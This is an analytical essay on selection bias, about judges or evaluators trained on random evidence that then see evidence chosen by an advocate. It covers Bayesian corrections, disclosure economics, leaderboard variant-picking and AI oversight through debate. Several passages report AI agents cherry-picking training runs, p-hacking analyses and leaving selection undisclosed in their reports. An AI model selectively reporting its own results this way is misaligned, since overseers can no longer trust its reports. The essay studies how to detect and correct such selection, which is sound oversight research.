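# Judges trained on random evidence and shown selected evidence: estimating, detecting and correcting the error

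## The judge, the evidence and the party who chooses it

People and machines often have to decide a question from only part of the evidence. If that part is chosen at random, the ordinary statistics of sampling apply. If a party who wants a particular answer chooses it, a judge can see only true facts and still form a false belief, because those facts are not typical of all the evidence. Statisticians study this problem as selection bias or reporting bias, and economists study it as strategic disclosure. It also arises in AI safety, when a weaker overseer has to assess a stronger system's work from the evidence the system chooses to present.

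The antidepressant reboxetine is a well-documented case. In *The drugs don't work*, hosted by PsychRights and reprinted by sgnews.ca (2012), the physician Ben Goldacre describes prescribing it after he read the published trials, appraised them critically and judged the drug safe and effective. *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues, 2010) then combined the published and unpublished trials. Seven trials had compared the drug with a placebo. The only published one had 254 patients and a positive result, while the other six, with almost ten times as many patients, found reboxetine no better than the placebo. Compared with other antidepressants, reboxetine did as well in published studies of 507 patients but worse in unpublished data on 1,657 patients. The published papers could mislead without containing any false numbers, because nearly three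 quarters of the patient data were unpublished, according to Medical Xpress' *Patients and doctors are being misled by published data on medicines* (2010).

The year before, IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medicines, had been more careful than Goldacre, because it asked how the available papers, and not others, had come to be available as well as what they showed. IQWiG's *Pfizer conceals study data* (2009) reports that it had found at least 16 trials, that nine of them lacked key information, and that the manufacturer refused to supply a complete list. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* adds that IQWiG could analyse about 1,600 of at least 4,600 patients and concluded that it could make no statement on benefit or harm.

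The *judge* is the person or model that sees some evidence and returns a verdict or a probability. The *pool* is all the evidence on a case that anyone could have shown the judge. *Random evidence* is items drawn from the pool without regard to which side they favour. *Selected evidence* is true items picked from the pool by someone who could see which side they favour. An *advocate* is a party who selects evidence and gains from one particular verdict. The *selection rule* is whatever determines which items in the pool reach the judge, who may or may not know the rule. A judge is *calibrated* if a fraction *p* of the cases to which it gives probability *p* turn out true. Checking this on one kind of evidence establishes calibration only for that kind.

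The restriction to true items separates this problem from lying. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) makes the same assumption in an economic model, where the receiver can verify each item, so the sender can only withhold items. Real advocates also lie, but fact-checking can catch lies. It can't catch selection, because every item shown is true. The judge usually can't tell how much is missing, either. In the model of *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), the receiver cannot verify whether the sender left data out, or even how much data the sender had.

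Juries, readers of published research and AI judges all assess evidence that others have selected. A jury hears the witnesses that the parties call, and *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a jury that mistakes such evidence for a random sample. Readers of research face publication bias, which *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment* defines as the tendency of authors to submit, or journals to accept, papers according to the direction or strength of their findings. Many people can contribute to this selection, with no single advocate directing it. In research on AI oversight, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested people who answered questions about a story they could not read, relying on arguments and verified quotations from experts who could. With one expert, assigned the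 wrong answer half the time, judges were right in 74% of cases, and 52% of their errors came from the expert obscuring the relevant evidence. More recently, the party choosing the evidence is often an AI agent reporting on its own work. In a test described in *Beyond fabrication* (2026), agents ran many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and disclosed this in passing or not at all. A reviewer who sees only the final report has little evidence of such selection. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned different personas drew different and often opposing conclusions from the same data, and 86% of their reports passed an independent AI review of their methods.

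### Two ways to read the same items

Bayes' rule says how a judge should revise the odds on a hypothesis *H* after seeing evidence *E*. For random evidence it reads

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

The last fraction compares how often such items occur when *H* is true with how often they occur when it is false. With selected evidence, the judge has learned something more than *E*. It has learned that the selection rule, applied to the whole pool, produced *E*. The rule keeps its form, but the likelihoods change:

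$$\frac{P(H\mid E\text{ shown})}{P(\neg H\mid E\text{ shown})}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\text{ shown}\mid H)}{P(E\text{ shown}\mid \neg H)}$$

$$P(E\text{ shown}\mid H)=\sum_{\text{pools}}P(\text{pool}\mid H)\;P(E\text{ shown}\mid \text{pool})$$

The final factor is the selection rule. When items are drawn at random, the rule does not depend on what they favour, and the second formula reduces to the first. A *naive judge* uses the first formula however the evidence was selected, while a *selection-aware judge* uses the second. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) deliberately model a naive judge, which updates correctly on each revealed fact but ignores that a debater may have chosen the fact strategically.

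The two readings can differ greatly. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, with both equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that flips four, six and nine were heads. Yudkowsky answers that the probability of the heads bias could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose what to report. Each head doubles the odds, so if the speaker had settled on those three flips before looking, the odds are 8 to 1 and the probability is 0.89. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, so the odds are 1 to 16 and the probability is 0.06. Now suppose the speaker is an advocate for the heads bias who names three heads, picked at random from those available, whenever there are at least three. A heads-biased coin produces at least three heads 99.7% of the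 time and a tails-biased coin 70% of the time, so the probability is only 0.59.

The naive reading is correct exactly when the judge was equally likely to receive the information in every possible world where it is true. Grünwald and Halpern (2014) give this condition in *Updating Probabilities*, drawing on an earlier theorem by Gill, van der Laan and Robins. In their example, a prisoner, *a*, knows that two of the three prisoners *a*, *b* and *c* will die, and asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will. The jailer names *b*. On the naive reading, *a*'s chance of survival rises from 1/3 to 1/2, which is right only if the jailer always names *b* when both *b* and *c* are to die. Such a jailer names *c* only when *b* will survive, so *a* is then certain to die. If the jailer instead tosses a fair coin whenever there is a choice, *a*'s chance stays at 1/3. Grünwald and Halpern conclude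 that the condition holds rather rarely. An advocate will normally violate it, because whether they present a given item depends on what else was in the pool.

A judge that allows for selection may even count an item as evidence for the opposite side. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) gives the example of a prosecutor who calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence. Taken at face value, the testimony makes guilt slightly more likely. But a juror who expects prosecutors to present their strongest evidence may infer that nothing stronger exists, and think innocence more likely. Selected evidence can still be useful, and selection sometimes helps. *Pedagogical learning* (Ouyang and Frank, 2017) points to findings that examples chosen by a helpful teacher work best when learners know that a teacher chose them. The harm to the judge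 comes from assuming a selection rule that differs from the one actually used.

### Inference error and coverage error

A judge trained on random evidence can go wrong on selected evidence in two quite different ways, and the remedies differ too.

*Inference error* comes from reading selected items as random ones. It occurs even if the judge knows exactly what random items mean. In the coin example, a judge who knows both biases perfectly but treats the advocate's three heads as random flips arrives at 0.89 instead of the correct 0.59. Seeing another million random flips would not help, because the judge already knows both biases.

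*Coverage error* arises because the judge rarely or never saw sets like the selected ones in training. Suppose a model learns to name handwritten digits from six pixels chosen at random from a 28-by-28 image. Somebody then picks six positions in the upper left quarter, before seeing any image, and always shows the model the pixels there. The choice of positions carries no information about the digit, so the model is right to ignore how they were chosen. But a random draw puts all six pixels in that quarter only about once in 4,300 tries, so the model has had almost no practice with such sets. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar criticism of some methods for explaining classifiers, because they take a model trained on complete inputs and query it with most of the input masked.

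An advocate usually causes both errors at once, which makes them hard to tell apart from a test score. Broader training can reduce coverage error, but inference error remains until the judge takes some account of the selection rule.

### Why judges train on random evidence

One reason to train on random evidence is that a few past cases yield many labelled examples. A single case with a known answer and a pool of 20 items yields 15,504 different sets of five, each with a correct label. Jethani and colleagues train their evaluator in this way, keeping or masking each feature with probability one half, which they describe as "mimicking any potential selection of the input". *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, because the subsets do not depend on the input, the model comes to approximate the probability of the label given the values shown, which is the posterior in the first formula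 above. The training therefore covers any set that might be selected, but it does not teach the model what to infer from the fact that a set was chosen. This suits Jethani and colleagues, who want to know what the chosen features show by themselves, but a judge facing an advocate also needs to account for how the evidence was chosen.

It is also hard to know in advance how the advocate will select evidence. A judge trained against one selection rule may do badly against another, and an advocate who can study the finished judge will adapt to it. Current AI systems do not select consistently either. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that frontier agents refused to select results in one setting but p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses in another, trying several analyses and reporting the one that gave the wanted result. It is hard to say which behaviour a training set should imitate.

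In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) train their judge beforehand on random pixels of handwritten digits. They reject the alternative of training judge and advocates together and rewarding the judge for matching the true answer, because it "assumes knowledge of the truth at game time", which oversight has to do without. They took their method from *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, where Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) train a student network on random examples, freeze it, and only then train a teacher network to pick examples for it. Milli and colleagues argue that two networks trained jointly can settle on an arbitrary code, with a picture of a giraffe standing for "dog". Jethani and colleagues found that one jointly trained pair classified digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel, because the selecting network had already recognised the digit and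 passed on the answer through its choice of pixel. Such a score depends on the selector knowing the right answer and passing it on, and an advocate for the wrong answer would not pass it on.

The objection about truth seems to me independent of any code, and it has limits. Where there is an archive of settled cases, there are also true labels, and a designer could add selected evidence to the training set.

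### The running example

A small model gives numerical answers to most of these questions. A claim is equally likely to be true or false. The pool holds 20 items, and each item independently favours the claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. The judge knows these figures and sees five items.

If the five items are a random draw, each favourable item multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each unfavourable item divides them by 1.5. The logarithms of these factors add up, as Kovařík and Carey explain for independent evidence, so the change in the odds depends only on the number of favourable items minus the number of unfavourable ones.

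| Favourable items out of five | Odds on the claim | Judge's probability | Share of random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.59 | 0.884 | 4.4% |
| 4 | 3.38 | 0.771 | 16.8% |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.600 | 28.8% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.400 | 28.8% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.229 | 16.8% |
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.116 | 4.4% |

If the judge accepts the claim whenever it assigns a probability above one half, it is right 68.3% of the time. It is also perfectly calibrated. Among random draws with five favourable items, 88.4% come from true claims, which matches the judge's probability, and the other rows match too. The judge has no coverage error because it uses the exact formula. But its calibration is guaranteed only for random draws. Even when the claim is false, the pool contains eight favourable items on average, more than enough to fill the judge's five places.

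## Estimating in advance how far a judge can be misled

In this model, an advocate for the claim looks through all 20 items and shows five favourable ones if the pool has them. Otherwise, the advocate shows every favourable item and fills the remaining places with unfavourable ones. The judge still has the right figures for random items, so any mistake is purely an inference error, and a short calculation gives its size.

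### The calculation for one advocate

If the naive judge sees five favourable items, it treats them as a random draw. Such a draw would be all favourable for 7.8% of true claims and 1.0% of false ones, so the judge puts the probability that the claim is true at 0.884.

But the advocate did not draw five items at random. The advocate can show five favourable items whenever at least five of the 20 are favourable, which has probability

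$$P(\text{five favourable shown}\mid\text{true})=\sum_{j=5}^{20}\binom{20}{j}\,0.6^{\,j}\,0.4^{\,20-j}=0.9997$$

$$P(\text{five favourable shown}\mid\text{false})=\sum_{j=5}^{20}\binom{20}{j}\,0.4^{\,j}\,0.6^{\,20-j}=0.9490$$

The ratio is now 0.9997/0.9490 = 1.053, and the correct probability is 1.053/2.053 = 0.513. The judge should have moved from 50% to 51%, but it moved to 88%.

The naive judge's answer corresponds to what Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, call a receiver's *naive belief*. This is the belief the receiver would hold after seeing the disclosed results and assuming that the sender had disclosed every result obtained. Assuming a random sample is slightly different, but it gives the same answer here. A judge who thinks the five items are all there are and a judge who thinks they are five random items out of 20 both arrive at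 0.884, because neither infers anything from the items not shown.

The advocate's selection makes the naive judge's verdicts less accurate, as well as its probabilities. The judge was right 68.3% of the time with random evidence, but is right only 50.2% of the time with evidence the advocate selects. It then accepts almost every claim, because it needs only three favourable items and even a false claim's pool has at least three 99.6% of the time. A selection-aware judge, which knows the advocate's rule, is right 52.5% of the time. Its probabilities are calibrated, but it can't recover the information that the advocate's selection removed.

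That small advantage comes from the rare cases where the advocate has fewer than five favourable items. When the naive judge sees four favourable items and one unfavourable, it assigns the claim a probability of 0.771. But this advocate shows an unfavourable item only when there is no fifth favourable one, so the other 15 items must be unfavourable too. With four items for the claim and 16 against, the odds are 1.5⁻¹², and the correct probability is 0.008.

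### Changing the pool, the number shown and the strength of the items

The same calculation works whenever the judge sees *K* items from a pool of *N*. Let *s* be the chance that an item favours a true claim, and 1 − *s* the chance that it favours a false one. When all *K* items shown are favourable, the naive judge multiplies the odds by (*s*/(1 − *s*))ᴷ. The correct multiplier is the chance of at least *K* favourable items among *N* if the claim is true, divided by that chance if the claim is false.

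| Pool | Shown | *s* | Advocate can fill every place: claim true | Claim false | Naive probability | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.6 | 7.8% | 1.0% | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.6 | 83.4% | 36.7% | 0.884 | 0.694 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.6 | 99.1% | 78.3% | 0.884 | 0.559 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.6 | 99.97% | 94.9% | 0.884 | 0.513 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.6 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 0.884 | 0.500 |
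| 20 | 3 | 0.6 | over 99.99% | 99.6% | 0.771 | 0.501 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.6 | 87.2% | 24.5% | 0.983 | 0.781 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.6 | 59.6% | 5.7% | 0.992 | 0.913 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.7 | over 99.99% | 76.2% | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.8 | over 99.99% | 37.0% | 0.999 | 0.730 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.9 | over 99.99% | 4.3% | over 0.999 | 0.959 |

Most of the table follows a rough rule. If the claim is false, the pool holds *N*(1 − *s*) favourable items on average. When that number is well above *K*, the advocate can nearly always fill all *K* places with favourable items, whether or not the claim is true, so a full set is almost no evidence for the claim. When the number is well below *K*, a full set is hard to produce for a false claim and remains good evidence. With 20 items and *s* = 0.6, the number is eight, so five favourable items are weak evidence and 12 are strong evidence.

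Stronger items can reduce the error in the judge's probability while increasing the error in its odds. Raising *s* from 0.6 to 0.8 makes a full set much more informative and narrows the gap between the naive and the correct probability from 0.37 to 0.27. But the naive judge's odds are now 1,024 to 1 when they should be 2.7 to 1, so they are too high by a factor of about 380, compared with seven in the original example. The error in the odds matters if the decision requires near certainty, or if somebody later combines the judge's odds with other evidence.

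### Measurements and the best of many tries

The items are often numbers, such as effect sizes or test scores. Suppose each is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A naive judge takes the numbers at face value or averages them, like the receiver in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*. If an advocate reports only the highest of *n* measurements, the judge overestimates the true value, on average, by the expected maximum of the *n* errors. The probability that this maximum is below *x* is Φ(*x*)ⁿ, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, because all *n* errors must be below *x*. The mean and spread of the maximum can be calculated from this by numerical integration.

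| Measurements taken | Expected error of the highest | Standard deviation of the highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.43 |

The first few measurements add most of the error. Going from one measurement to ten adds about 1.5 standard deviations, and going from ten to 20 adds only another third of a standard deviation.

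An advocate can still mislead the judge when showing several measurements. The five highest of 20 errors average 1.21 standard deviations. A naive judge who averages five measurements expects a standard error of 1/√5, or 0.45, so a true effect of zero will typically look 2.7 standard errors above zero. A larger sample does not help if the advocate discards the same share. The top quarter of a very large pool averages 1.27 standard deviations too high, and the naive judge becomes more certain of the wrong value as the number shown grows.

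Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers, is a real case. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers could test several variants privately and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from an academic laboratory. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but their main experiment is simple enough to judge on its merits. They entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

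The intervals around the two scores in that experiment extend about 21 points either way. If they are the usual 95% intervals, the standard deviation of the error is about 11 points, and a gap of 17 points between identical models is not unusual. The largest of 27 errors is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so a developer who entered 27 equally good models and published the best score would gain about 22 points from luck.

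Real variants also differ in quality. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Part of such a gap is real, and a developer who releases the better version misleads nobody about that part. If the errors have variance σ² and the true differences between variants have variance τ², both normal, error makes up an expected σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the winner's lead. The total gain in the paper's simulation is unclear. The paper's summary gives about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20, even though the gain should grow with the number of variants. An 11-point voting error would produce only 17 to 20 points in either case, so much of the simulated gain presumably comes from real differences in skill.

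These calculations assume that the errors are independent. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because the part of the error that all the variants share doesn't affect which one is selected. Errors are correlated on benchmarks with a fixed list of questions, where related models tend to fail on the same ones. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) considers scenarios in which 27 correlated variants require the same significance threshold as between 5 and 19 independent ones.

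It is easy to measure the wrong correlation, though. For five versions of one small model, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 across all the test questions but only 0.46 for the overall score that decides the ranking. That score gives two benchmarks equal weight, and the smaller one, with 1,319 questions, contributes 91% of the score's variance. With 27 variants, a correlation of 0.90 implies an inflation of about 0.6 standard deviations, while 0.46 implies about 1.5. The difference disappeared when Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects in the larger benchmark instead of single questions, which raised the correlation for the overall score to 0.92.

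Outsiders seldom know how many variants a developer tried, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden tries there could be before a published lead loses its support, given a lower limit on the correlation. They examined 394 claims on one leaderboard that a model beats the one ranked just below it. Even assuming no selection, 391 had too little support. Another claim lost its support once they allowed for three or more tries. On a newer version of the leaderboard, a lead of 3.01 standard errors remained supported after all the adjustments they report.

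### What a rational judge infers from silence

A fully rational judge also draws conclusions from what the advocate has not shown. Suppose an advocate holds one verified test score from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and wants the judge to think it is high. If advocates always kept quiet, the judge would expect 5.5, so anyone with a 6 or more would do better to show it. Silence would then mean a score from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so advocates with a 4 or a 5 would show theirs. Silence would now mean 1 to 3, which makes it worth showing a 3, and then a 2. Only an advocate with a 1 has no reason to show it, so the judge takes silence to mean a 1.

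Economists call this *unravelling*. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, traces it to Grossman and Hart (1980), Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981). It assumes that disclosure costs nothing, that the judge can verify what it sees, and that everyone knows the advocate has the information. In experiments, many people draw the inference only in part.

In the running example, unravelling would work if the judge knew that the pool held 20 items and the advocate could show as many as they liked. A judge who saw five favourable items would conclude that the other 15 were unfavourable and put the probability at 0.017. An advocate with 12 favourable items would therefore show all 12, and the judge would learn the exact contents of the pool.

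The limit of five items prevents this. An advocate with 12 favourable items looks the same as one with five, and neither can prove how many more there are. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) model this kind of limit in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. They distinguish concealment, where the sender leaves available places empty, from selection, where the sender fills the places with the best items from a larger pool. In one equilibrium of their model, the sender always shows the *K* most favourable items, where *K* is the limit, and the receiver allows for this. They prove that as the pool grows and *K* stays fixed, the correlation between the truth and the receiver's response falls to zero.

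The fall need not be steady. Farina and colleagues credit Fishman and Hagerty with showing this in 1990 for a sender who shows a single yes-or-no item. In the running example, when the advocate may show only one item, the correlation between the truth and a rational judge's probability is 0.20 for a pool of one item, 0.23 for two, 0.22 for three and 0.19 for four. As the pool grows, a favourable item becomes weaker evidence, but an unfavourable one becomes stronger evidence because the advocate shows it only when every item in the pool is unfavourable. The second effect is larger at first, so the correlation rises before it falls.

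Farina and colleagues assume that the receiver knows the size of the pool, and they acknowledge that this is often untrue. A judge who doesn't know the size can infer much less from what the advocate leaves out. Suppose the advocate shows every favourable item and nothing else, and the judge sees five. If the judge knows the pool had 20 items, the correct probability is 0.017. If the pool is equally likely to have had five items or 20, the probability is 0.48, because the five items shown may be the whole pool. An advocate with a large pool and weak evidence can benefit from this uncertainty.

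The opposite error is also tempting, which is to trust five favourable items because the pool may have been small. Return to the advocate who can show only five, and suppose the judge gives a 90% chance that the pool held exactly five items and a 10% chance that it held 20. It would be wrong to take a weighted average of 0.884 and 0.513, because a full set is itself a sign of a large pool. The judge should average the likelihoods:

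$$\frac{0.9\times0.0778+0.1\times0.9997}{0.9\times0.0102+0.1\times0.9490}=1.63$$

This gives a probability of 0.62, so the evidence loses most of its weight if the judge thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the advocate had 20 items to choose from.

This suspicion also hurts honest advocates. In the model of Dai and colleagues, a sender runs a public experiment and may then run more in private, disclosing whichever results they like. If the receiver knows that the sender can run at most *t* further experiments, the sender can prove that nothing is hidden by running *t* deliberately uninformative ones and disclosing them all. If the receiver is unsure of the limit, the sender cannot prove this. Dai and colleagues show that when this uncertainty is large enough, and the sender could gain by selecting from further results, the sender does worse in every equilibrium than if they could promise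 to run no more experiments. An advocate with nothing to hide may therefore want a credible way to reveal the size of the pool.

### When selection helps a judge who expects it

Selected evidence can be better than the same amount of random evidence. *Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares *n* random measurements with the *n* highest from a larger set, for a judge who knows the size of that set. Which is better depends on the distribution of the data.

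For example, a judge might assess a claim from one measurement of a quantity that is 0 if the claim is false and 1 if it is true, with both equally likely. The measurement has a normal error with standard deviation 1. If the measurement is random, the best rule is to accept the claim when the result is above 0.5, and the judge is wrong 30.9% of the time. If an advocate instead takes five measurements and reports only the highest, a naive judge who keeps the 0.5 cutoff has an error rate that rises to 42.2%, almost always from accepting false claims. A judge who knows about the five measurements raises the cutoff to about 1.6 and is wrong 22.3% of the time, less often than with a random measurement.

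The explanation is in the last column of the earlier table. Selection raises the reported number by an amount that an informed judge can subtract, but it also changes the spread. With normal errors, the highest of five has a standard deviation of 0.67, compared with 1 for a single error, so what remains after the subtraction is a more precise measurement. With exponentially distributed errors, which have a longer upper tail, the highest of five has 1.21 times the standard deviation of a single error, so selection makes the measurement less precise even for a judge who expects it.

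The working paper behind the article, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), gives the exact condition that determines whether selection helps or hurts a judge who sees one reported measurement. It depends on the curve log(−log *F*(*x*)), where *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is at most *x*. The highest of *k* errors has distribution *F*(*x*)ᵏ, so selection raises this curve by log *k* everywhere. If the curve is a straight line, raising it is the same as moving it to the right, so selection adds a constant to every result and makes no difference to a judge who knows *k*. This happens only for the Gumbel distribution, a standard model of extreme values. If the curve is concave, as for normal and logistic errors, it is steeper at higher values, where selected errors tend to fall. The results are then more tightly bunched, and the judge gains. If the curve is convex, as for exponential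 errors, the judge loses.

For several measurements the condition uses the *reverse hazard rate*, the density of the data divided by its distribution function, *f*/*F*. Selection helps if, for any two true values θ′ > θ, the ratio

$$\frac{f(x\mid\theta')/F(x\mid\theta')}{f(x\mid\theta)/F(x\mid\theta)}$$

increases with *x*. If the ratio decreases, and the highest possible value of the data does not depend on θ, selection harms. Normal errors again satisfy the first condition. With normal errors, the judge's decisions even approach those of someone who knows the truth as the advocate's pool grows without limit.

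This last result seems to contradict Farina and colleagues, whose receiver learns nothing from a very large pool. The results differ because they concern different kinds of evidence. A favourable yes-or-no item looks the same whether the claim is true or false, and a large pool always contains enough of them for an advocate to show. But the highest of many normally distributed measurements still rises and falls with the true value. Yes-or-no evidence is therefore more dangerous, and the running example uses it. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) studies a clinical trial in which everything takes one of two values. It finds that when accepting a bad treatment has serious consequences, selective reporting harms even an evaluator who expects it.

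For measurements, the benefit depends on the judge knowing how many the advocate took. A judge who allows for 10 when there were 100 will still overestimate by about one standard deviation. In the 2018 draft of the same paper, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen find that uncertainty about the number tends to reduce the benefit, though a judge who is unsure whether there were one or two normally distributed measurements can still do better than with random evidence. They also show that a naive judge can occasionally gain from selection, if the errors are normal and the judge was strongly inclined to reject. Because the judge's cutoff is high, selection then leads it to accept many more true claims but few more false ones. I would not rely on this when designing a judge.

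The 2017 paper shows that normal errors no longer help if the judge sees only measurements above a fixed threshold, as readers might if journals published only large effects. The judge then loses even when it knows the threshold.

### An estimate for a new case

An advance estimate needs six quantities, and there is a reasonable assumption to fall back on for each.

1. The odds before any evidence. If nobody knows them, report the factor by which the evidence should multiply the odds, and let the user supply the rest.
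2. The strength of an item: how often it favours true and false claims or, for measurements, the standard deviation of the error. Settled cases with randomly drawn items provide this. Without them, try a range of values, since the naive judge's odds are very sensitive to it.
3. The number of items shown. The judge can count them, but a designer should also ask whether the advocate could have shown more. If so, empty places are evidence.
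4. The size of the pool. If it is unknown, find the largest pool at which the conclusion would still stand. A judge who needs a probability of 0.7 can accept five favourable items in the running example only if the pool had at most nine. If there are plausible odds for different sizes, average the likelihoods, never the final probabilities.
5. The correlation between errors. For the best of many measurements, independence is the cautious assumption. A designer with data on similar families can use the lowest correlation found between any pair, as Yang and Chen recommend, because an average can hide one unusual variant that gives the advocate another real chance of a high score.
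6. The selection rule. If it is unknown, assume that the advocate shows the most favourable items available, which misleads a naive judge the most. An unfavourable item in the set does not rule out selection, since a careful advocate may include a few to imitate a random sample.

The inference error to expect from a naive judge is the difference between two probabilities calculated from these values, one as if the items were random and one with the selection rule included. This difference leaves out any coverage error.

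## Choosing what evidence to train the judge on

Training the judge on correctly labelled sets chosen by the advocate's own selection rule would reduce both coverage error and inference error, because the judge would learn from the labels how much evidence a selected set provides. But a judge trained on the wrong kind of selection can perform worse than one trained on random evidence.

### Random subsets

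Jethani and colleagues call the evaluator that they train on random subsets EVAL-X. For a batch of labelled cases, each training step shows or masks every item by the toss of a fair coin, then adjusts the model to give the correct labels a higher probability. The aim is to find the model *q* that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q(y\mid x_r)\big],\qquad r_j\sim\text{Bernoulli}(0.5)$$

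where *x* is a case, *y* its label, *r* the result of the coin tosses and *x*ᵣ the items left visible. A case with *D* items has 2ᴰ subsets, all equally likely, so the objective is an average with one term for each subset. Each term is largest when *q* gives the true probability of the label given the visible items.

A judge trained on random evidence cannot learn a code hidden in which items are shown, because the random selection doesn't depend on the label. For example, the top-left pixel is visible in training as often for sevens as for threes, so its visibility doesn't help to identify the digit, though its value may.

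In practice, one model may not learn every subset equally well. Jethani and colleagues checked this on artificial problems with 11 items, where they could train a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets. EVAL-X never scored more than 0.03 below the separate models on a ranking measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The test on handwritten digits shows how much a code can inflate accuracy. The jointly trained pair that could identify digits from one pixel came from an earlier method, L2X. Given the same pixels, EVAL-X was right 11.4% of the time, when guessing gives about 10%. Two other jointly trained methods also scored much lower under EVAL-X.

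| Method | Training | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | Joint | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | Joint | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | Joint | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | Predictor on random subsets | 93.8% | 86.7% |

REAL-X is Jethani and colleagues' own selector. Its predictor, like EVAL-X, learns from random subsets and never trains on the selector's choices. The selector learns to pick items that lead this predictor to give the correct label a high probability, with a penalty for each item shown. BASE-X uses the same optimisation method but trains both parts jointly, so the gap between 56.9% and 86.7% comes mainly from training the predictor separately.

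REAL-X has an advantage in this comparison because it is trained with a predictor of the same kind as EVAL-X. A test on chest X-rays used two radiologists as judges instead. The models classified hearts as enlarged or normal, and the radiologists ranked the regions each method had selected in 50 images by whether they were sufficient for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, against 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. EVAL-X's accuracy on the three joint methods' selections was only 52% to 54%, close to guessing between two classes.

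None of this protects the judge from an advocate. REAL-X does well because its selector is trained to raise the probability that the judge assigns to the correct label. If the selector's objective used a wrong label instead, the same procedure would train an advocate against that judge.

Choosing pixels by coin toss also gives the judge too little training on small sets. A digit image has 784 pixels, so the average training image shows 392 of them, with a standard deviation of 14. Nearly all training images show between 350 and 434 pixels, and the chance of a one-pixel image is effectively zero. EVAL-X's 11.4% may therefore include some error from this lack of coverage. The finding of a hidden code still holds, because no judge could read digits reliably from the value of one pixel, but we can learn little from the exact figure.

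In the running example, if a coin toss decided whether to show each item, only 1.5% of training sets would contain exactly five of the 20 items. The designer can fix this by first choosing a number of items within the range that advocates will be able to show, then drawing a random set of that size. The choice of items still doesn't depend on the label.

Matching the size may not be enough, because advocates show one-sided sets and random draws rarely produce them. If the judge sees 12 items, all 12 are favourable in about one random draw in 910, but the advocate can show such a set in a third of cases. The designer can give the judge more practice with one-sided sets by drawing many random sets and keeping a larger share of the one-sided ones. This doesn't distort what the judge learns, as long as the decision to keep a set depends only on the items in it and each rejected set is replaced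 by a draw from a new case. Redrawing from the same pool until five favourable items turn up would distort it, because every pool with at least five favourable items would eventually supply such a set, just as if the advocate had picked it.

With these precautions, random subsets can nearly eliminate coverage error, but they leave the inference error untouched.

### A selector that wants to help

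If the judge trains together with a selector that is given the right answer and is meant to choose informative items, the two can succeed with items that are not informative. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of photographs of boats and islands, where sea and sky appear equally often in both classes. If the selector happens to show the sea slightly more often when there is a boat, the judge learns to answer "boat" when it is shown the sea, which rewards the selector for showing the sea even more consistently. Eventually the selector shows the sea for every boat and the sky for every island, and the judge is right every time without being shown a boat or an island.

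A single item can be enough for such a code. The position of one visible pixel out of 784 can encode 784 different messages, and only ten are needed to name a digit. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the full case determines the label and there are at least as many items as classes, a selector and judge trained jointly with a penalty on the number of items do best when the selector shows at most one.

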